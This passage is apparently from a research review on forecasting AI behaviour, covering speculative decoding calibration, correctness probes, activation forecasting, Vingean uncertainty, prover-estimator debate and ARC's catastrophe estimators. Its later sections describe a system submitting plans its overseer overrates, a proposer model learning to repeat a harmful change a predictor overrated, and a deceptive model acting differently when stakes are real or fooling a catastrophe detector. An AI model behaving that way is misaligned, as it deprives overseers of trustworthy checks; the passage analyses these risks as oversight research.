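| DSpark | 5.57 | 5.12 | 3.49 |

DSpark's yields are what we would expect if every token had the same independent chance of acceptance within each task, about 89% for maths, 87% for code and 74% for chat. All three draft models use the large model's internal values for the text so far, which gives them an advantage over a separate small model that is given only the text.

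The order isn't the same for every pair of models. In *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, Abdellatif (2026) used the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama to draft for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The acceptance rate was highest for chat (57%) and lowest for maths (52%). Abdellatif covered only the first 64 tokens of each answer and scored the draft model's top few candidates instead of tokens sampled from its probabilities, so these rates aren't directly comparable with DSpark's.

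The choice of test prompts can distort the result. Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026), in *SPEED-Bench*, warn against the common practice of measuring speed on random strings of tokens. The large model sometimes treats such a prompt as noise and replies with a stock acknowledgement, which is very easy for the small model to draft.

### Whether the confidence is calibrated

DSpark has an extra output that estimates the probability that the large model will accept each drafted token, given that it has accepted the earlier ones. Multiplying these estimates gives the chance that the large model will accept the draft up to a given point. The serving system uses this chance to decide how many tokens to check, because on a busy server, checking a token that is unlikely to be accepted takes up capacity that another user's request could use. This decision depends on the probabilities themselves,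 so ranking the tokens correctly isn't enough.

Multiplying the per-token estimates compounds small errors. If the estimate is 90% for each token and the true rate is 87%, the estimated chance that all five tokens survive is 59%, but the true chance is 50%. Cheng and colleagues therefore recalibrate the running product from left to right, choosing the correction at each position that minimises the expected calibration error (ECE) on held-out data.

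On a set of chat requests, the raw estimates had an ECE of 3–8% and were overconfident. Recalibration reduced the average ECE to about 1%. The estimates also ranked a surviving token above a rejected one 81–90% of the time. These results are some of the best evidence of calibration for any predictor of a language model, though they concern only the next few tokens. The setting is unusually favourable because every check reveals the right answer, which provides new data for recalibration without extra computation.

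Liu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding*, found that draft models usually spread their probability across tokens more evenly than the large model does. The two models agreed on the most likely token around 70% of the time or more, but when they agreed, the draft model typically gave that token a lower probability. Liu and colleagues call this underconfidence. They correct it by raising each of the draft model's probabilities to the power 1/T, where T is called the *temperature*, and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

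In the three-token example, T = 0.5 changes the draft probabilities to 0.595, 0.381 and 0.024, which raises the acceptance rate from 0.80 to 0.82. At T = 0, the draft model would always propose A, and the rate would fall to 0.70. In the experiments, temperatures of 0.4 to 0.6 worked well for most pairs. For one GPT-OSS-120B draft model, tokens per check rose from 3.10 to 3.43.

But this gain doesn't show that the draft models were miscalibrated. The acceptance rate depends on the absolute difference between p and q, so it rewards overconfidence, like the faulty "calibration error" in the study of program outputs. Suppose the large model assigns 100% to A in 70% of contexts and 100% to B in the rest. A draft model that can't distinguish these contexts is calibrated if it always assigns 70% to A and 30% to B, but assigning 100% to A would raise its acceptance rate from 58% to 70%. DeepSeek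 trained DSpark mainly to reduce the absolute difference between p and q, which may be why lowering the temperature of a DSpark draft model for Qwen3-14B brought no further gain.

### From tokens to whole answers

Frequent acceptance of single tokens is weak evidence that a draft model could predict a whole answer. In maths, the large model accepted DSpark's first drafted token about 93% of the time. At that rate, the chance of it accepting every token in a 150-token solution is about 1 in 50,000. In Abdellatif's experiment, the large model accepted three drafted tokens in a row only 14–18% of the time.

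Speculative decoding hides this problem because the large model corrects the draft every few tokens, so the draft model never has to continue from its own mistakes. The acceptance rate also gives every token equal weight, but many tokens just finish a word or a stock phrase. A draft model could have 199 tokens of a 200-token solution accepted and still get the final number wrong.

To predict a longer passage, a small model must also choose tokens that fit together. DFlash predicts all seven tokens at once, as if they were independent. If a reply could begin with "of course" or "no problem", DFlash can propose "of problem". On chat, the acceptance rate of its tokens fell from 72% at the first position to 63% at later ones, counting only cases where the large model had accepted all the earlier tokens. Eagle3 writes its tokens in order, and its rate rose from 53% to 74%, since later words are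 easier to predict once the earlier ones are fixed. DSpark adds a small correction that depends on the previous token, while keeping most of DFlash's speed.

For most purposes, nobody needs the exact wording in advance. It is more useful to know whether the answer will be right.

### Predicting whether an answer will be right

In 2022 José Hernández-Orallo, Wout Schellaert and Fernando Martínez-Plumed proposed training a separate model, an *assessor*, to predict whether an AI system will succeed at a task. The assessor learns from the system's past results. It can then make a prediction from a new task alone, without running the system.

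In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) compared assessors with a *linear probe*, which uses the large model's *activations*, the numbers inside the network. They recorded the activations after the model had read a question, just before it started to answer. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly, averaged them separately for questions it got wrong, and drew a line from the second average to the first. A new question's score is the position of its activations along this line. Results from 160 questions were enough to build a fairly good probe, and a probe built from 2,560 did as well as one built from 48,540.

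The study covered six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained the assessors and probes on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested them on other subjects. They also asked each model to state its confidence. For each method, the table gives the probability that a question the model gets right is scored above one the model gets wrong, averaged over the six models. Random guessing would give 0.50.

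| Questions | Assessor | Stated confidence | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia (same source as training) | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Simple sums | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The assessor, which had no access to the model's internals, did slightly better than the probe on familiar questions. But much of what it had learned seems to have been specific to trivia, because on other subjects it lost most of its advantage over guessing. The probe transferred much better to new kinds of factual question. On simple sums, however, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence scored 0.91 and the probe scored 0.84.

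Neither method transferred to GSM8K, whose problems take several steps of reasoning. Probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well, so the activations contain some information about success there, but in a different direction from the one for trivia. This is possibly because a model can recognise a name it knows as soon as it reads the question, while a mistake in a calculation may arise only as it writes the answer. The models are also old, and the study didn't use prompts that make them reason at length.

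These figures measure ranking, not calibration. The probe's score isn't a probability, and the study doesn't convert it into one. A conversion fitted on one subject could be badly wrong on another, even if the ranking stayed just as good. The six models correctly answered 46% to 80% of the questions about cities, but only 11% to 44% of those in GSM8K. Calibrated probabilities for a new subject would require some of the model's results on that subject.

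The probe also takes more compute per question than an assessor, because the large model has to read the question. Reading the question still takes much less compute than writing a long answer.

### Predicting a judge's grade

Many tasks have no single right answer, so developers often ask a large language model to grade the responses. In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict such a grade before they answer. Eleven models, with 0.9 to 120 billion parameters, tried to predict whether the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, would rate their own answers "great", "ok" or "bad".

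Given only the question, most of the smaller models did no better than guessing, and some did worse. Larger models did better, especially those trained to reason. The researchers then gave each model a "report card" with its most common grade on each of the study's five datasets, which made many of the small models much more accurate. Fine-tuning on past grades had a similar effect. It raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B by an average of 52 percentage points and that of Llama 3.1 8B by 7, but lowered that of the smallest model by 2.

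Much of this improvement may come from learning base rates. If a small model gets "bad" on nearly every competition maths problem, it can predict its grades accurately by recognising competition maths and always answering "bad". Ashley and colleagues note that fine-tuning worked best for the smaller models, whose grades varied least. Their results don't show how well the models can predict which questions within a dataset they will answer well. The test questions came from the same five datasets as the report cards and the training examples, so the study doesn't test transfer to new kinds of question. The models predicted grades without probabilities, so the study doesn't measure calibration.

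Calibration matters for *routing*, the application Ashley and colleagues have in mind, in which a small model answers the questions it can handle and passes the rest to a larger one. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, the large model is right 95% of the time, and using it costs an extra 0.10. Passing a question on is then worthwhile whenever the small model has less than an 85% chance of being right. If the small model predicts a 90% chance when the real chance is 70%, it answers the question itself and loses 0.15 on average. Some questions are also too hard for the large model, so a good router needs a forecast for both models. Ashley and colleagues left testing a complete routing system to future work.

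### Forecasting activations before the first token

A probe predicts one property of an answer, chosen in advance. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) instead forecast the large model's activations during the answer, from which one can later read many properties. They mainly forecast the average activation over all of an answer's tokens at one layer of Qwen3.5-9B. Their forecaster is a smaller neural network that takes Qwen3.5-9B's activations on the prompt as input.

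They trained it on 500,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with four sampled answers to each. On new prompts from the same source, the forecasts explained 87% of the variation between prompts in average activation. They explained 73% on WeirdChat, a collection of prompts that lead to unexpected behaviour, and 68% on a set of prompts with strict formatting instructions. On WeirdChat, 53% of the forecasts were closer to the actual average for their own prompt than to the average for any of the other 2,659.

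The same prompt can lead to different answers, so He and Jiralerspong also trained two forecasters to predict the range of possible activations. The predicted variance was between 1.3 and 2.0 times the variance among the actual answers to a prompt. He and Jiralerspong treat a ratio of 1 as ideal, so these forecasts would be underconfident.

But a calibrated forecast should be wider than the spread of the answers, because it has to cover the error in the forecaster's estimate of their average as well as the random choice of tokens. If the answers to a prompt have a variance of 1 around their average, and the error in the estimate has a variance of 0.5, a calibrated forecast for a single answer needs a variance of 1.5. For one of the two forecasters, the researchers chose the width that scored best on held-out answers, which would favour this extra width. Coverage would show whether the forecasts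 are too wide, but the study doesn't report it.

One use for such forecasts is to screen prompts for harmful behaviour before the model answers. He and Jiralerspong trained classifiers to recognise behaviours such as deception from the activations of real answers, then applied them to forecast activations. The forecaster's training data included some WeirdChat prompts. In all four groups of behaviours, classifiers using the best-guess forecasts identified bad answers better than a classifier that worked directly from the prompt's activations, though some of the gains were small. Forecasting the whole range of activations instead of the average brought no consistent improvement. The test used a fixed model, and such forecasts may be less useful if a stronger system adapts to them.

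In another experiment, Qwen2.5-7B read the prompt, and the forecaster used its activations to predict those of other models. With 100,000 training prompts, the forecaster explained 81% of the variation in Qwen3.5-9B's activations, compared with 86% when it used that model's own activations from reading the prompt. For Gemma 4 12B, from a different company, the figures were 82% and 85%. Training the forecaster requires activations from the target model's past answers, but the target doesn't have to read the new prompt. However, Qwen2.5-7B is not much smaller than either target, so this method saves computation because no model has to write the answer. The experiment doesn't show whether a small model could forecast a very large one.

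## Weaker overseers anticipating stronger systems

Someone who could predict every move of a better chess player could play equally well by making the predicted moves. A weaker player therefore can't predict all of a stronger player's moves, but can still confidently predict who will win. Similarly, an overseer weaker than the AI system it watches can't anticipate everything the system will do, but may be able to put calibrated probabilities on the results.

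### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The idea goes back to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once submitted a story about greatly amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it, according to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this to forecasting in *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences. He would guess that Garry Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster would both play whatever moves looked best to Yudkowsky himself, but he would still expect Kasparov to win. Similarly, a passenger in a strange city can't predict any of the driver's turns but can predict that they will reach the airport, knowing only that the driver wants to get there, plans well and knows the city.

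Calibrated probabilities for the moves don't determine the result of the game. If Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov in 1997, has 20 legal moves, a forecast of 5% for each is calibrated but has no sharpness. Arbital describes a second player, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random according to a forecaster's probabilities for Deep Blue. In any position, the forecaster gives both players the same probabilities, yet expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly. This is possible only because of logical uncertainty. With enough computation, the forecaster would know Deep Blue's move and give it 100%, and RandomBlue would then play the same moves as Deep Blue.

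The forecaster should also assume that an unexpected move by Deep Blue is probably better than anything the forecaster could see, while the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

Unpredictability alone is not evidence of skill. A reader of Yudkowsky's *expected creative surprises* pointed out that an opponent who moves at random is also unpredictable, and that you become more confident of beating it with each strange move. To forecast the result, you need to know what the player is trying to achieve and how good it is at achieving it. In chess both are easy to find out, but an overseer may be unsure of an AI system's goals.

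The argument does not hold for very simple games such as noughts and crosses, where a weak player can already know the best moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* also restricts the claim to prediction without the help of a machine, since anyone with a copy of Deep Blue can find its next move by running it. Doing so saves no computation, because it runs the target computation itself.

### Stockfish's win probabilities

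Stockfish, a free chess program far stronger than any human, can display its chances of winning, drawing and losing. A copy of its source code on Hugging Face contains the formula

win probability = 1 / (1 + e^((a − x)/b)),

where x is the score that the program's search gives the position. The win probability is 50% when x equals a, and b determines how gradually it rises. Putting −x in place of x gives the probability of losing, and the rest is the probability of a draw. Stockfish divides x by a before displaying it, so a displayed score of +1.0 means a 50% chance of winning.

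In September 2026 the developers refitted the formula to 109 million positions from 2,046,412 games, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026). The values of a and b depend on how many pieces are left. In a typical middlegame a is 304 and b is about 61, so the chance of winning is 8% at an evaluation of +0.5, 50% at +1.0 and 92% at +1.5. At 0.0, 98.7% of games are draws. So the result of a level game is far easier to predict than its moves, even when neither player is stronger.

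These probabilities come from a narrow class of games, those between versions of Stockfish of almost equal strength. An earlier update, Next Chess Move's *Tweak and update the WDL model*, had limited the data to games in which each side used one processor thread and had 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. According to Stockfish's documentation, faster games have fewer draws, and the program can win from a position with a negative score if its opponent is weak.

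The curve is much flatter for humans. The forum post *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* quotes the chess site's formula, which is based on games between strong amateurs. At +1.0, the formula gives an expected result of 59%, counting a draw as half a win, compared with 75% for Stockfish against itself. According to lecture notes from the University at Buffalo, the slope of such curves depends on the players' ratings, so no single conversion works for everyone.

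The formula also goes out of date as the program changes. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026) reports that the developers raised a from 377 to 385 in January 2026. In September they lowered it to 304. If b stayed about the same, the January formula would have given a 21% chance of winning in September positions where the true chance was 50%.

So someone who can't predict Stockfish's moves can still forecast its games well. But the forecasts depend on x, which comes from Stockfish's own search, and a weak player judging the position unaided would do much worse. The developers can trust x because they can compare it with millions of undisputed results. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (2020) reports that the original formula matched the data closely, especially for win probabilities between 5% and 95%. An overseer who relies on an AI system's own assessment of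 its plans needs a similar record of results, and may not have one for the plans that matter most.

### Choosing the option with the best forecast

When an overseer uses forecasts to choose between a system's proposals, even unbiased forecasts can overstate the value of the chosen proposal. Suppose there are 100 plans whose true values follow a standard normal distribution. The overseer's estimate of each plan is its true value plus an independent error, also standard normal. The estimates are unbiased because the errors average zero whatever a plan's true value. But the plan with the highest estimate has an average estimate of 3.55 and an average true value of 1.77.

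The largest of 100 standard normal numbers averages 2.51. Each estimate is the sum of two such numbers, a value and an error, so its standard deviation is √2, or 1.41, and the largest estimate averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Value and error vary equally, so on average each makes up half of a high estimate.

Halving every estimate restores calibration. Plans with a halved estimate of 1 have an average true value of 1, and the top-ranked plan's halved estimate also matches its true value on average. With 10,000 plans instead of 100, the highest halved estimate and that plan's average true value both rise to 2.72. Selecting the plan with the highest estimate therefore leaves a calibrated predictor calibrated, as long as the plans come from the distribution used to calibrate it.

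This protection disappears if someone searches for plans that the predictor overrates. Suppose a system knows the overseer's errors and submits the plan, out of 100, that the overseer overrates most. The plan's estimate averages 2.51 and its true value averages 0. Halving the estimate still leaves it at 1.25 on average, or 1.93 if the system searches 10,000 plans. The overseer could correct for the search by shrinking every estimate to zero, but the estimates would then carry no information.

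A system can do this without intending to. In the experiment where GPT-6 Sol predicted the gains from changes to training programs, the model proposing the changes received rewards for high predictions and learned to repeat a harmful change that GPT-6 Sol overrated.

### Prover-estimator debate

One way to protect a predictor is to make its errors hard to find. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) propose a game that rewards one AI system, the *prover*, for finding errors in the probabilities given by another, the *estimator*. A human judge who can't answer the original question only has to settle one small part of it.

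The game is a response to a weakness in earlier forms of AI debate. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes, but a dishonest prover argues that it is prime. The prover divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A fast primality test shows that one of these ten subclaims is false, but neither side can find out which. In the earlier debates, the opponent had to pick out the false subclaim to win. In the new game, it only has to give probabilities:

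1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability for "yes". A random draw with that probability decides whether the prover gets a small initial reward for its answer.
2. The prover breaks the question into a few subclaims that together determine the answer. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. The prover states whether the estimator's earlier probability was too high, too low or about right. A random draw from the new probabilities picks one combination, which implies an answer of 1 (yes) or 0 (no). If the prover said "too low", it receives the implied answer minus the earlier probability, and if it said "too high", it receives the reverse. Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.
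4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats with that subclaim as the new question.
5. At the lowest level, the human judge gives the answer, and the prover bets on how it differs from the estimator's probability.

If the estimator gives "yes" a probability of 80% but its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%, a prover who says "too high" gains 0.2 on average. The stakes rise each round so that catching the estimator later outweighs earlier losses.

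The estimator can respond to the false primality argument by assuming that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be false, which gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and claims that the 90% estimate is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero.

### Stability and its correction

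An estimator can misuse the same tactic against a sound argument. If all ten subclaims are true, it can still act as if exactly one were false. Its estimate for the conclusion is then completely wrong, but its probability for each subclaim is only ten percentage points too low, so the honest prover can win little. The game can't distinguish a sound argument of this kind from a flawed one, so it rejects both.

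Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ·ε of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10. Arguments from many independent pieces of evidence have a lower ρ. Suppose an argument concludes that most of nine studies favour a drug, because six of them do. The conclusion is wrong if two of the six are overturned. If those two are chosen at random, each favourable study is wrong a third as often as the conclusion, so ρ is 3.

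The 2025 version of the paper had an error in this definition, which invalidated its main theorem. The definition limited changes in conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given the others. The corrected version, from July 2026, limits changes in each subclaim's overall probability. The difference matters because the estimator can link the subclaims' errors, as in the example where exactly one of ten is always false.

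The corrected theorem has two parts. In both, d is the number of levels of subclaims.

- *Completeness:* if an honest prover can answer every subclaim and has a ρ-stable argument, its expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful the estimator is. If each of the two conditions fails on at most 1% of questions, this holds for at least 98% of them.
- *Soundness:* for every prover there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to its share of correct answers divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small number η. This holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable.

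With ρ = 3 and d = 3, an honest prover's expected reward is at least 1/81, or 0.012. The expected reward of a prover that is right 60% of the time is at most 0.007 plus η. An overseer can therefore tell from the average reward whether training has produced a prover that usually answers correctly.

Stability also determines how long training takes. With nine subclaims at each of three levels, a useful signal takes on the order of 3³, or 27, debates if ρ = 3. If every subclaim is essential, it takes on the order of 9³, or 729, which is no better than checking subclaims at random. Every subclaim is usually essential in a mathematical proof, and the paper suggests leaving proofs to proof-checking software.

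The human judge is much weaker than the prover, but the estimator is not. Although the estimator doesn't have to settle the subclaims, its size grows in proportion to 2^(3q)/η², where q is the number of subclaims at each level, and each of its steps may call the prover. The factor 2^(3q) is 512 for three subclaims and 134 million for nine, so the guarantee is practical only for very small q.

The proof of soundness builds the estimator by repeated correction, as in the regularity lemma. Each correction requires the true answers to the subclaims, which may be infeasible to compute, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training would find a good estimator. The paper reports no experiments. Its guarantees apply only to average payoffs, so a particular debate can still reward a wrong answer. They also don't cover systematic mistakes by the human judge.

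### Predicting actions from stated beliefs

A simpler source of predictions is the system's own answers to related questions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number, interpreted as a model's degree of belief, can predict what the model will do. They used 500 cases in each of three areas:

- Whether a patient has chronic kidney disease.
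- Whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf.
- Which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

For each case, the researchers gave nine language models 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet. The researchers inferred the model's belief from one group of answers and used it to predict the other. Unlike an assessor, this method predicts what the system will choose, whether or not the choice is right.

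In one version, a model with belief z that should act whenever the probability is at least t does so with log-odds

α + β·(logit z − logit t),

where logit p means ln(p/(1 − p)), and α and β come from the model's other decisions. For example, with z = 30%, t = 20%, α = 0 and β = 1, the model acts 63% of the time. With β = 3 it acts 83% of the time. The larger β is, the more strictly the model follows the threshold.

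More capable models were generally more predictable. For the strongest models, the predictions ranked 80–95% of pairs of cases correctly and explained about 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Scores for weaker models were much lower. The method also worked well for the strongest models on an area or type of decision it had not been fitted to, but its accuracy fell considerably for weaker models. Weaker models also changed their decisions when the same problem appeared as a bet instead of a probability threshold. This effect almost disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model examined for it.

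This is consistent with Vinge's observation, because the predictor gets the judgement of whether the patient is ill from the model's own answers and doesn't have to work it out. The step from that belief to a simple yes-or-no decision is what becomes easier to predict in a more capable model. Predicting a chess move is different because most of the difficulty is in finding the move.

The method usually saves no computation either, because it takes at least one answer from the model to predict another. For the best models, one stated probability retained over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. The method would help when it is safe to ask the system but not to let it act. Even then, the overseer should ask the same copy of the system that will act. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, about half of the variation in the stated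 probabilities for that case depended on which line of reasoning preceded them.

The study measures ranking and explained variation, so it doesn't show whether the predicted probabilities are calibrated. The models also had no incentive to answer deceptively. A deceptive system could answer the harmless test questions consistently and act differently when the stakes were real, and these tests would not detect it.

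### Training against estimated failure probabilities

The Alignment Research Center wants to avoid relying on what a system says or does in tests. It starts from a simple training scheme in which a *catastrophe detector*, perhaps a team of AI models that investigates each output, labels outputs as catastrophic or not. One process searches for inputs that make catastrophes more likely, while another adjusts the model to make them less likely.

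The organisation points out two main flaws. A model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it, and if catastrophes are rare, estimating their probability by sampling takes far too long.

Its network estimators are meant to solve the sampling problem. Suppose the detector raises an alarm only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of an alarm is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing one alarm by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but a few million runs are enough to roughly estimate the three separate probabilities.

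The estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate, although each separate probability is unchanged. Training against the estimate makes this kind of error more likely, for the same reason that searching for overrated plans does. Training rewards any change to the model that lowers the estimate, whether the change makes catastrophes rarer or only makes them harder for the estimator to detect.

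The full proposal therefore calls for an estimator that stays accurate under such a search. Training would build up an explanation of the model to help the estimator, and would continue until the estimated probability of a catastrophe was acceptably low. Producing the explanation could double the compute needed for training, which the organisation considers a minor drawback.

A researcher at the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the organisation doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding a model's structure and describing it to an estimator. It has also spent very little time on realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. It plans to learn about these inputs from samples, on the grounds that training may have shaped the model to fool its overseers, but nothing has shaped real-world inputs to do so. This seems reasonable for inputs from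 ordinary users, but less so for inputs from people trying to cause a failure or from other AI systems. The researcher says the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what behaviour to reward.

Models that can fool the detector are also an unsolved problem. The organisation hopes to recognise outputs that look good for the wrong reasons by checking whether the model produced them in an unusual way. Nobody has turned this idea into a precise conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold. Without a solution, even a perfect estimator would only give the probability that the detector raises an alarm, and such a model could keep that probability low while still causing catastrophes.
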